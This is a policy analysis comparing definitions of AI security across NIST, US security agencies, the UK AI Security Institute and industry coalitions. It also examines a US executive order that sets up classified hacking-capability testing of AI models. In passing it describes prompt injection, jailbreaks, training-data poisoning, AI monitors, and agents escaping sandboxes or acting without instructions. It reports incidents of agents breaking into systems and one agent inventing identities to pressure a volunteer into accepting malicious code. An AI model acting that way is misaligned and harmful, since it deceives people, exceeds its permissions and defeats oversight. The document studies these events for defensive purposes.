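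Although the definition of a control incident excludes attackers, most of the recommended defences come from cybersecurity. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need, to route their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and to restrict channels through which agents could coordinate or copy a model's weights. They also advise developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which in effect puts the agent in the attacker's place in a threat model. The comparison has limits because the agencies also recommend giving agents clear instructions about the limits of their task, a measure nobody would rely on to stop a human attacker.

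Johnson reports that the agencies also caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress the same month that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on such systems because the volume of data was so large.

The agencies defined only one type of incident, so this is not an official American definition of AI security. But they published the practices as "Joint Cybersecurity Information", and one of the three authors is the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, so US security agencies evidently regard uninstructed behaviour as part of their job, whatever they would call the field.

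### Schemes that combine the meanings

NIST has tried to cover several meanings in one document. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply NIST's general guidance on managing cyber risk to AI. Their draft of December 2025 has three focus areas:

- **Secure** is about protecting an organisation's AI systems, including models, agents, prompts and data, along with the supply chains and other systems they rely on.
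- **Defend** is about using AI for cyber defence, for example to sort through thousands of alerts and pick out the real threats.
- **Thwart** is about preparing for attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing malicious emails.

These are nearly the same three aims that ETSI gave its AI security group in 2019. "Secure" matches the narrow meaning. "Thwart" concerns outward harm, because someone harmed by an AI-written email may not use AI at all. "Defend" describes a use of AI more than a kind of harm. However, a company that uses AI to sort its alerts must also protect that AI from attackers. Megas and colleagues write that each area enables the other two.

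The outward part of the profile is much narrower than the British institute's remit because the profile covers only cybersecurity. A criminal's use of a chatbot to write malware falls under Thwart, but using one to design a pathogen is outside the profile, although Kyle put such weapons first on his list.

The profile is also unfinished. In mid-November 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, used the new federal term but still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed the December 2025 draft as the latest. That draft had drawn more than 1,400 comments. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April working session, describes two of the difficulties commenters raised.

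For each focus area, NIST's draft ranked the desired outcomes from 1 to 3, so the same outcome could have different ranks under Secure and Thwart. Commenters found this confusing, and NIST preferred to drop the ranks, partly because priorities vary between, for example, hospitals and shops. The draft also used the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever AI seemed to change nothing. Encrypting a model's weights, for example, is no different from encrypting other stored data. Some commenters replied that language models have problems that standard controls do not cover, such as prompt attacks and weight extraction. NIST proposed to write instead that it had identified no AI-specific considerations for a cybersecurity programme.

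Feedback on the draft supported developing the profile, so presenting the three meanings together was evidently the easier part. NIST ran into trouble when it tried to rank what organisations should do first. Without those ranks, a company with a limited budget will have to decide for itself how much to spend on securing its own AI and how much on resisting other people's AI.

NIST used three different scopes in other documents that autumn. The October guidance, which its testing centre wrote with the security agencies, concerns uninstructed actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, applies the term "SI incidents" to cyberattacks on AI systems as well as to harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The bulletin came out of a May workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. A week after the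 bulletin, NIST (2026) released a draft update of its attack taxonomy, focused on attacks against AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The documents don't contradict each other, because they have different purposes, but a supplier that claims to "follow NIST on AI security" could mean any of them.

Qi and colleagues argue that anyone managing AI risk should state and pursue both safety objectives and security objectives, partly because a security failure and a safety failure are often two stages of the same event. They do not propose one term to cover everything.

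They argue for keeping the objectives separate partly because the two fields treat probability differently. Safety engineers minimise the average loss, while security engineers minimise the worst loss an attacker can cause, and these aims can favour different products. Suppose one filter blocks 99% of the harmful answers that ordinary users encounter by accident, but a well-known trick defeats it every time. A second filter blocks only 90% of them but resists the trick. The first filter is better for safety and the second for security, and a single score for "protection" would hide the choice between them.

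Qi and colleagues think that people who care only about determined attackers may reject a simple measure that prevents many accidents because an attacker could get around it, and that people who care only about accidents may forget about attackers. As evidence that attackers get overlooked, they counted words in a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models. "Safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with AI security problems. A word count is weak evidence, since a company can discuss jailbreaks under the heading of safety.

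The example from medicine is stronger. In the United States, a general duty to make medical devices safe did not reliably lead manufacturers to think about attackers. They already had to follow rules on managing safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress followed with legislation in 2022.

Diplomats also have a reason to distinguish safety from security. Qi and colleagues point out that Chinese and Russian each have a single word, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*, for both. American officials often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in American systems, so they had to specify which they were offering. Governments that want to cooperate on AI could face the same problem, because it may be harmless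 to share a method for preventing accidents but not the details of a successful attack.

The *International AI Safety Report* goes furthest in classing harm done by AI systems as a safety matter. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues discuss criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks as forms of malicious use. They place loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. Kyle's list of security risks therefore largely matches what this report treats as safety risks. The British government commissioned the report, and its secretariat sits inside the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The institute thus supports a report that treats biological weapons as a safety matter, although Kyle justified the institute's name by calling them a security matter.

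### Six events compared

The table shows whether each of six events counts as a security matter under five of these approaches. Some entries are interpretations, because Kyle was describing an institute's remit and the American agencies were defining a type of incident, so neither meant to define the whole field.

| Event | Lin and colleagues (narrow definition) | Kyle (UK institute) | NIST, NSA and CISA (control incident) | Megas and colleagues (NIST profile) | Qi and colleagues |
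|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies a frontier model's weights | Yes | Not by itself | No | Yes, under Secure | Yes |
| An outsider poisons a model's training data | Yes | Not by itself | No, even if the model later acts on a backdoor | Yes, under Secure | Yes |
| Hidden text makes an agent pay a thief | Yes | Probably, as fraud | No, because an attacker gave the instruction | Yes, under Secure | Yes |
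| A user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets advice on biological weapons | Yes | Yes | No, because the user asked for it | The jailbreak, but not the weapon | The jailbreak, but not the weapon |
| An agent leaves its task unprompted and breaks into a company's server | No | Yes, if serious | Yes | Unclear, because no person ordered the break-in | No, a safety matter |
| A lender's model unfairly rejects applicants from one group | No | No | No | No | No, a safety matter |

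No event is a security matter in every column, and only the biased decision is not one in any column. The narrow definition covers the four events with an attacker and the control incident covers the agent that acts unprompted, so an organisation could adopt both without counting any event twice. Neither covers the fraudster who openly asks an unguarded chatbot for scam letters. Only Kyle's approach and, within cybersecurity, the Thwart area would cover him.

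Jailbreaks come closest to being generally agreed on, but what a tester would look for depends on the definition. Under the narrow definition, the test ends once the chatbot gives an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. Kyle's institute is much more concerned with whether the advice would help anyone build a weapon.

The last row depends heavily on how the bias arose. If somebody had poisoned the lender's training data so that the model rejected people from one neighbourhood, the applicants would receive the same refusal letters, but the event would be a security matter under the definitions of Lin and colleagues, Megas and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues. The lender could learn of the poisoning only by investigating, and a security team told to leave bias to others may have no reason to start.

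## The case for a joint definition

Lin and colleagues, the British government and the American agencies each chose a meaning of AI security that suited their own purpose, without needing the others' agreement. Supporters of a joint definition want companies, universities and governments to settle the meaning together. Their argument has four steps: each sector knows things the others don't, practitioners face too many overlapping frameworks, no organisation can make the rest use its definition, and flaws in AI systems fit badly into the existing channels for reporting software flaws. Different people have argued for each step. Most were calling for closer cooperation in general, and only some asked for common definitions.

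### What each sector knows

Georgetown University and Stanford University held a workshop on attacks against AI in July 2022, attended by people from industry, academia, law and government. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), describes what each group lacked. It notes that many academics studied attackers who could change individual pixels in an image before it reached a model, which real attackers may be unable to do. Cybersecurity specialists could help identify more plausible threats, but many company security teams lacked the machine-learning expertise to notice an attack on a model. When a 2019 executive order required federal agencies to document any authority they had over AI, many gave superficial answers or none.

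A definition written by only one of these groups could easily have missed threats that the group tends to overlook. Academics might have focused on attacks that alter an image's pixels, and security teams might have left out attacks they couldn't detect.

A more recent example comes from a letter dated 17 November 2026, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published. According to the letter, unauthorised AI agents had accessed customer accounts at major US banks, and the banks sometimes could not tell whether a customer had sent the agent. The bank can see the login, the customer knows what they asked for, and the developer may have records of what the agent did. The letter urged the federal Super Intelligence Task Force to convene developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies to improve cyber defence, but it did not ask them to define anything.

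Others have already tried to pool this knowledge. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) came out of a meeting that the philanthropic organisation held with the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. They invited researchers from industry and academia because expertise on AI agent security was "fragmented". *Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents a similar agenda, which the AI security company Irregular wrote with RAND and others after hearing from more than 20 experts in frontier labs, industry, government and academia.

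This step is a good reason to consult all three sectors, but it does not require them to decide together. NIST could collect much of the same knowledge by publishing a draft and inviting comments, as it did with its Cyber AI Profile.

### Too many frameworks and no common authority

Organisations that write security guidance are among those complaining that there is too much of it. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says students who ask which AI security framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. The SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes a practitioner who opens ten documents and finds ten definitions of "AI risk". OWASP's *MOSAIC* warns that teams facing inconsistent terminology may combine incompatible approaches or "disengage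 entirely and rely on hope".

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly argues that two prominent threat catalogues, OWASP's top-ten list and MITRE ATLAS, are partial solutions, with limited coverage of AI agents and of the link between attacks and harmful content. Cisco responded by publishing its own framework, which adds to the number practitioners have to choose from.

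There is good evidence that the frameworks overlap, but much less evidence that the overlap causes harm. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* linked 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. SANS says that the harm from fragmentation "shows up as real incidents", but the survey figures it gives are about skills shortages. In that survey, 60% of organizations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps. Better training might help these organizations more than a common definition would.

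Differences between definitions matter when a buyer relies on a supplier's claim. The charter of the industry coalition CoSAI (2024) covers model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection, but excludes "malware generation" and "phishing content generation". NIST's draft profile covers criminals who use AI to write malicious emails, and the UK AI Security Institute has a team working on criminal misuse. A supplier could therefore follow CoSAI's guidance without anyone testing whether its chatbot writes phishing emails, while a British official might assume that "AI security" included such a test.

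None of these organisations can correct the others. ETSI can require European standards bodies to adopt its text, but it has no such power over NIST or CoSAI. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* argues that AI technologies cross borders and industries, so no country, company or institution can deal with their security problems alone.

A joint definition would have no legal force either, unless legislators or regulators adopted it. Its advantage is that organisations may be more willing to use a definition they helped to write, which is also the main reason consultation by a single body might not be enough.

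### Reporting flaws in AI systems

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell its maker privately. The maker writes a fix, and after an agreed period the flaw becomes public. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives published flaws a number, so that the software's users can check whether they are affected.

Musser and colleagues gave several reasons why flaws in AI systems are harder to handle. Fixing a model may mean retraining it, which can be expensive and can make it perform worse on ordinary tasks, and some flaws may have no fix at all. A flaw can also disappear when the developer adds new data, or affect only some of the customised copies of a model. It may also be unclear what counts as a flaw. For example, sunglasses can make facial recognition less reliable, but most people who wear them aren't trying to attack the system.

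The workshop's participants still thought CVE and related processes were probably broad enough for many AI flaws. They wanted security specialists and machine-learning researchers to adapt these processes together, and did not think the differences justified creating separate ones.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took the opposite view and called the use of existing methods "doomed to fail". Their group included people from companies, a Swiss university and Germany's federal cybersecurity office. They listed seven differences between ordinary cybersecurity and AI security:

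- **Secrecy:** Outsiders can often inspect the faulty part of a program, but developers keep many models and training data confidential, so nobody else may be able to check a report.
- **Known weaknesses:** Almost every model is open to some known kind of attack. A catalogue of weaknesses is therefore less useful than information about which ones attackers exploit.
- **Volume:** An attack may depend on a single query, so there could be far more incidents than a slow, careful procedure can handle.
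- **Missing fixes:** A publication deadline gives a software maker time to repair a flaw. If nobody can repair the model, publication may mainly help attackers.
- **Unclear origins:** The cause may lie in the training data, in weights reused from another model or in the code, and proving which may be impossible.
- **Context:** Confusing red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but much less so in a supermarket checkout that recognises apples.
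- **A blurred boundary:** Copying a model's file and imitating the model from its answers cause the owner a similar loss but call for different defences.

They also proposed remedies, such as having organisations share harmful inputs in batches, which would cost less than handling each one separately and give developers time to prepare. A company that could not reveal its model could demonstrate the cause of an incident on a public one. For instance, if a string of text made its chatbot repeat private training data, the company could show that the string had the same effect on the public model. An independent body would receive the reports, check such demonstrations and keep sensitive details confidential.

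"Doomed to fail" looks too strong, because several of these remedies adapt existing practices, such as model cards (documents that describe a model's design and intended use). Bieringer and colleagues also write that it "remains undetermined" whether gradual adaptation could cope with AI security incidents. They argue from the differences and do not report a trial of any reporting system. They largely agree with Musser and colleagues about what makes AI flaws difficult, and disagree mostly about how much of the existing system can be kept.

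The lack of a place to share AI incidents dates back to at least 2023, when Musser and colleagues found no specialised, trusted forum in which organisations could do so confidentially. In June 2025, Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws, and only one, with 32 entries, used anonymous reports. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* still found "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing AI failures in confidence.

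SAFE, the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, would collect reports of incidents and near misses, tell affected organisations and turn the lessons into advice. The proposal cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a precedent. Its drafters belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, and include people from NVIDIA, Cisco and Hugging Face. They want independent governance so that no vendor controls the findings. Muncaster (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that the alliance does not represent the whole industry.

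SAFE also differs from Bieringer and colleagues on what people should report. They limit AI security incidents to those that attackers cause, whereas SAFE would also collect operational failures. If an agent escaped from its sandbox without being told to, its operator could presumably report the escape to SAFE but not to the body that Bieringer and colleagues propose. Databases built on these two definitions would give different counts of AI security incidents, even if every company reported honestly. That is a strong reason to agree on what counts as a reportable incident, which is a smaller task than defining the whole field.

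### The AI Security Policy Forum

The most direct attempt to agree on terms began at the AI Security Policy Forum in Arlington, Virginia, on 21 April 2026. Shoshana Cox, who leads global AI policy at the OWASP AI Exchange, organised the forum, and SANS co-hosted it. Rob van der Veer, the exchange's founder, led the session.

The forum was invitation-only and followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not say who said it. Most of the main participants write standards or guidance. According to MOSAIC, the group that emerged from the forum, journalists and representatives of academia, government, the Aspen Institute and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also attended.

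Goldman (2026) reported in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* that people in the field had not agreed on what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure, or on how the answer should vary between uses and between a model and the tools around it. They also had not settled whether guidance should focus on a system's capabilities or on outcomes. Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, said the participants were still trying "to define what machine learning security actually is".

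The participants did agree to keep working together as MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination. It has eight founding members: NIST, SANS, CoSAI, the Berryville institute, the Center for Internet Security, the Cloud Security Alliance and two OWASP projects. NIST is the only government body among them, and none is a university. Members remain independent, so NIST and CoSAI can each keep using their own scope.

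MOSAIC plans to agree on common definitions of basic terms, including safety, security and risk. In May, the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) announced that working groups would start immediately and would first work on terminology and aligning existing guidance. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* set 1 August 2026 as the date for a final charter and described the shared definitions as in progress.

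OWASP has also released a test version of a shared taxonomy that links terms and controls in different standards. It could help a company see that two documents use different words for the same attack, but not decide whether phishing emails belong under AI security when the documents differ on that.

### The National Academies meeting

At the request of the National Science Foundation, the National Academies held their own meeting on research priorities for securing AI systems in Washington on 20 and 21 April. The two events overlapped on the second day. *Securing AI Systems* (National Academies, 2026) lists speakers from all three sectors, including Microsoft, Meta, several universities and NIST.

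The organisers scheduled a 100-minute session called "Defining AI Security" on the first morning. It was meant to distinguish AI security from traditional cybersecurity and AI safety, and to identify "key concepts, stakeholders, system boundaries, and shared vocabulary". The panellists were Jonathan Petit from the chip company Qualcomm, Siwei Lyu from the University at Buffalo and Giovanni Vigna from the University of California, Santa Barbara. Greg Shannon of Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory, moderated, and Howie Shrobe of DARPA was to lead the discussion with the audience.

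Later sessions covered threat models, the use of established security principles, agents, and ways of testing AI security. That order makes sense because the choice of threat models and tests depends on the definition.

However, the Academies had already decided part of the question by setting the project's scope. *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, the National Academies project that includes the meeting, deals mainly with protecting AI systems and puts less weight on the use of AI for cyberattack or cyber defence. That scope is close to the narrow definition and leaves little room for two of the three areas in NIST's profile, which cover attackers' and defenders' use of AI. Someone always has to set the scope of a joint process, and that person can influence the definition before discussion begins.

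The project will end in an issue paper on the limits of conventional cybersecurity, new threats to AI systems, new defences and gaps in knowledge. D’Amico (2026) wrote in *Securing AI Systems* that the paper would set out research priorities and gaps to help researchers coordinate their work. In August 2026 the Academies still listed it as "In progress", and there is no sign that they have published it since. Nobody outside the project can yet tell whether the paper will define AI security, or what the session on definitions contributed to it.

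In June, the Academies published a different document, which *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) describes as a "rapid expert consultation" on the effects of AI on cybersecurity in general. It recommends better software, stronger security practices and faster responses to threats across society. It also acknowledges the National Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience, which convened the April meeting, for a discussion that spring. But the consultation is not a substitute for the issue paper, which will put less emphasis on AI's effects on cybersecurity.

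### The OECD.AI proposal

*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, concentrates on practical cooperation between countries. It suggests pooling resources to deal with prompt injection, AI agent security and model poisoning, with efforts led through the G7 group of rich democracies and the OECD's partnership on AI.

The first is a set of shared benchmarks and testing environments. Countries and research organisations would use standard methods to measure poisoning risks, agent weaknesses, prompt injection and jailbreak resistance. For prompt injection, the article recommends tests in which attackers adapt and automate their methods, because a defence that blocks known prompts may fail against slightly different ones. Results from different countries would then be easier to compare, if testers also used the same threat model.

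The article also proposes better channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. It shares Bieringer and colleagues' view that AI flaws often fit existing disclosure procedures badly. The channels would carry attack techniques, defences and lessons learned, while protecting details that could help attackers.

Shared design references would help developers build secure systems from the start. They would cover threat modelling, risk management and security standards for important components, such as model weights. An agent's designer might use them to decide which tools the agent can reach and what it may store in memory, since an attacker could plant instructions there that affect later conversations. Regular talks between governments, researchers and companies would help identify where this guidance is most needed.

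Most of this concerns attacks on AI systems, although the article also calls for institutions to assess how frontier AI could speed up the discovery of software vulnerabilities. It explains what it means by AI security but does not ask governments to adopt a single definition. It presents aligned methods as the way to make progress, so it supports joint work more clearly than it supports a joint definition. It is also only a proposal, and suggests that France's G7 presidency could start by aligning priorities for research and testing.

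### Would a joint process produce anything useful?

The two events in April give some support to the view that such meetings produce plenty of talk and no usable text. The Academies were still working on their paper in August, and MOSAIC promised definitions in its roadmap but did not include them. Even Van der Veer, the founder of the OWASP AI Exchange, had modest expectations. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026), he told OWASP's board that at worst MOSAIC would be a map of initiatives and a few issues to align on, such as terminology. He added "Great!", and said that at best it would help many organisations speak with "one voice".

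However, people from different sectors have written useful texts together. The 2022 workshop led to a report within nine months. It defined an AI vulnerability and made recommendations that most participants supported, although its authors did not necessarily agree with every one. NIST's attack taxonomy also had authors from government, academia and industry. In both cases, a named group had the job of writing. MOSAIC's founders preferred "lightweight coordination" to more committees, which probably makes it easier for organisations to join. But its working groups will still need someone to draft each definition and a way to settle disagreements.

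Another objection is that the sectors can share tests without sharing a definition, as the organisers of the prompt-injection competition did. OWASP's crosswalk also connects 25 frameworks without requiring a common definition of AI security. A company can use the crosswalk to find controls against prompt injection whether or not it thinks AI security includes biased decisions.

This is a strong objection to making all testing wait for a definition, but a weaker one when a buyer, insurer or regulator asks whether somebody has tested enough. The crosswalk can show that a company has no control for one of the 51 listed vulnerabilities, but not that the lists omit a harm. If nobody has tested whether a bank's email assistant will write scam letters, only the bank's own definition of AI security can determine whether that is a gap.

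The sectors could deal with much of this problem by agreeing on a separate name for each scope. A supplier would then have to say whether it had tested for attacks on the assistant, misuse by its owner or harmful actions that nobody requested. CoSAI could continue to exclude phishing emails and the British institute to study criminal misuse, as long as neither called its part the whole of AI security.

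## The case for leaving the definition to government security agencies

The members of MOSAIC have to persuade one another, and any of them can ignore the result. A government can instead tell a security agency to decide which dangers matter and how to test for them. President Trump did so on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA the leading role in deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. The order determines what the government tests for, although it does not define AI security. For a company about to submit a model, what the government tests for probably matters more than a definition.

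### What security agencies have to offer

A security agency's main advantage is that it knows who the attackers are and what they can already do. A university researcher might find that a model can break into a practice network, but would struggle to tell whether this would help a hostile state whose own hackers may have had the same ability for years. The NSA, which spies on such states, is better placed to judge. It can also run tests that a standards group could hardly run. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites reporting by The New York Times that NSA staff used Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

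Security agencies can also keep a test secret. A realistic test of hacking ability contains weaknesses and ways to exploit them, so publishing it could help attackers. Developers might also train their models on the published tasks, deliberately or by collecting them from the web. A high score would then be poor evidence of how a model performs on unfamiliar systems.

Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, says in Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) that a traditional regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours" after completing the necessary process. He prefers a flexible arrangement where the government and AI companies exchange information and respond quickly to problems. Trump's order gave officials 60 days to produce a test and a framework for using it, whereas ETSI set up its AI security group in 2019 and published its threat ontology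 in 2022.

That comparison is somewhat too favourable to the government, because ETSI had to write something that organisations across Europe could read and use. A president can also revoke an order as quickly as he signs it. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis for members of the US Congress, notes that Trump's order repeats some tasks from an AI order of October 2023, which he had rescinded on 20 January 2025. A company that plans its testing years ahead may prefer a slower process if the result lasts longer.

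Finally, security agencies answer to elected politicians. The NSA's director works under a cabinet secretary and the president, and Congress controls the agency's budget and can question its officials. Voters have no such control over an AI company or a standards committee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* quotes Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, saying that federal agencies need to agree quickly with others on "the right security layers". She wants the government to lead the testing of frontier models, but with help from the national laboratories and from specialists in biological and nuclear security as well as cybersecurity, so her argument supports government leadership more than it supports the NSA.

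### How the order's testing scheme works

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They must consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST. NIST, which has written much of the public American guidance on AI security, is therefore an adviser.

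The agencies must first develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn its model's results.

They then need a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director determines this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The wording is loose and might give the director only the power to set the threshold, but Defense One and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both understand it to include deciding which models meet the threshold.

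The order also directs officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order counts back from the release to partners, which could come before the public release, although press reports often count from the public release.

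An earlier version of the executive order allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks calls the shorter period a "game changer" because companies can comply without delaying their releases. The shorter period helps persuade companies to take part, but it leaves testers less time to find problems.

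The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is partly to protect critical infrastructure. For example, a power company with early access could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals had anything as good. The order has no criteria for who qualifies.

Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that a company can decline the program but still has no say over whether the NSA labels its model.

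### What the benchmark measures

The benchmark covers AI security only in the outward sense of what a model can do to other people's systems, and is limited to hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as assessments of "offensive capabilities". They do not measure how well a developer protects a model's weights or whether the model obeys hidden instructions in its owner's email. They also exclude biological weapons, one of the UK institute's main concerns.

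Other parts of the order deal with different kinds of security. One sets up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, and another directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order's policy statement also mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft. The order is easy to misdescribe because it covers so many kinds of security. The Congressional Research Service reads the order as continuing a shift from AI safety to AI security, but its example of security is "protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks", which is the narrow sense that the benchmark does not measure.

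A test of hacking ability also doesn't show whether a model will hack something without instructions, because two models with the same ability could differ greatly in how often they use it unprompted. Nextgov reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs with agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

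### The August framework

On 3 August 2026, a White House official announced that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House withheld the document, the testing metrics and the start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The next day it presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework and that the administration did not plan to publish it.

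Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites these people as saying that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and even the developer's employees have limited access to it.

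Nolan adds that companies should submit models that are as close to launch as possible, and that officials from several parts of the administration will run the review. Testing a nearly finished model shows officials roughly what customers will get. But by then a company may already have used the model internally for months. OpenAI's agents were working on the evaluation of an unreleased model when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face that July.

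The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a strange gap in a scheme about hacking, because criminals can also try to remove the safeguards from models they download. The Trump administration has a commercial reason to be lenient with such models, since Cairncross wants American ones to become the world's preferred choice. It also has little influence over the Chinese companies that release many of the best. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

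The best defence of excluding developers is that the NSA doesn't need their permission to test a model it can download. But by then attackers would have the model too, and nobody could recall the copies.

Little is publicly known about how officials have used the framework since. In late August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said "We want access to all the models". He did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, and Defense One could not confirm that the programme was fully operating. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had been largely absent from the preview. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported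 that two senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it.

The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents.

### Missing definitions and gaps in coverage

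The Congressional Research Service published its analysis in July, before officials had finished the framework. It noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that it was unclear who would do the technical work on the benchmark and with what resources. It also said coverage could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to reveal the risks.

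A defender of the order could argue that the exact threshold has to stay secret, because developers who knew it could adjust a model to score just below it, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA. That justifies hiding the tasks and the passing score, but officials could still describe what the test covers. They could say, for example, that it covers finding unknown software flaws, exploiting them and moving through a network without human help, and keep everything else classified. Secrecy also doesn't explain why companies at the briefing reportedly received no clear definition of the main terms.

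Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* draws a related comparison with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria, and courts and independent experts can eventually review the records. The comparison is imperfect because details of AI security tests are more likely than details of drug tests to help an attacker. It is still fair for the criteria themselves, since a bank that wants a secure email assistant cannot ask its supplier to meet a definition that neither of them is allowed to read.

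The defender has a better reply to the objection about coverage. Companies have reasons to cooperate, such as good relations with the government and a say in choosing trusted partners. The label that Koopman complained about also helps, because the NSA can assess a model after release even if its developer refuses to take part in the programme. That still leaves a gap before release, when a warning would be most useful.

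Companies may also feel they have little choice. *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan's readers to expect a "de facto licensing regime". The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that remembers this may submit its next model without being ordered to. That would improve coverage but make the missing definitions a more serious problem, because companies would be complying with rules they could not check.

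The Congressional Research Service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' best models would be an attractive target for thieves. The high-security environments and detailed logs in the August framework are a sensible response, although nobody outside the programme can judge how well they work.

### One agency that sets and applies the standard

In a proposal published on 9 October by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with "no outside validation". If the benchmark has a flaw, nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch it. Its tasks might depend on one kind of software, so that a model trained mainly on that software would look more dangerous than it was.

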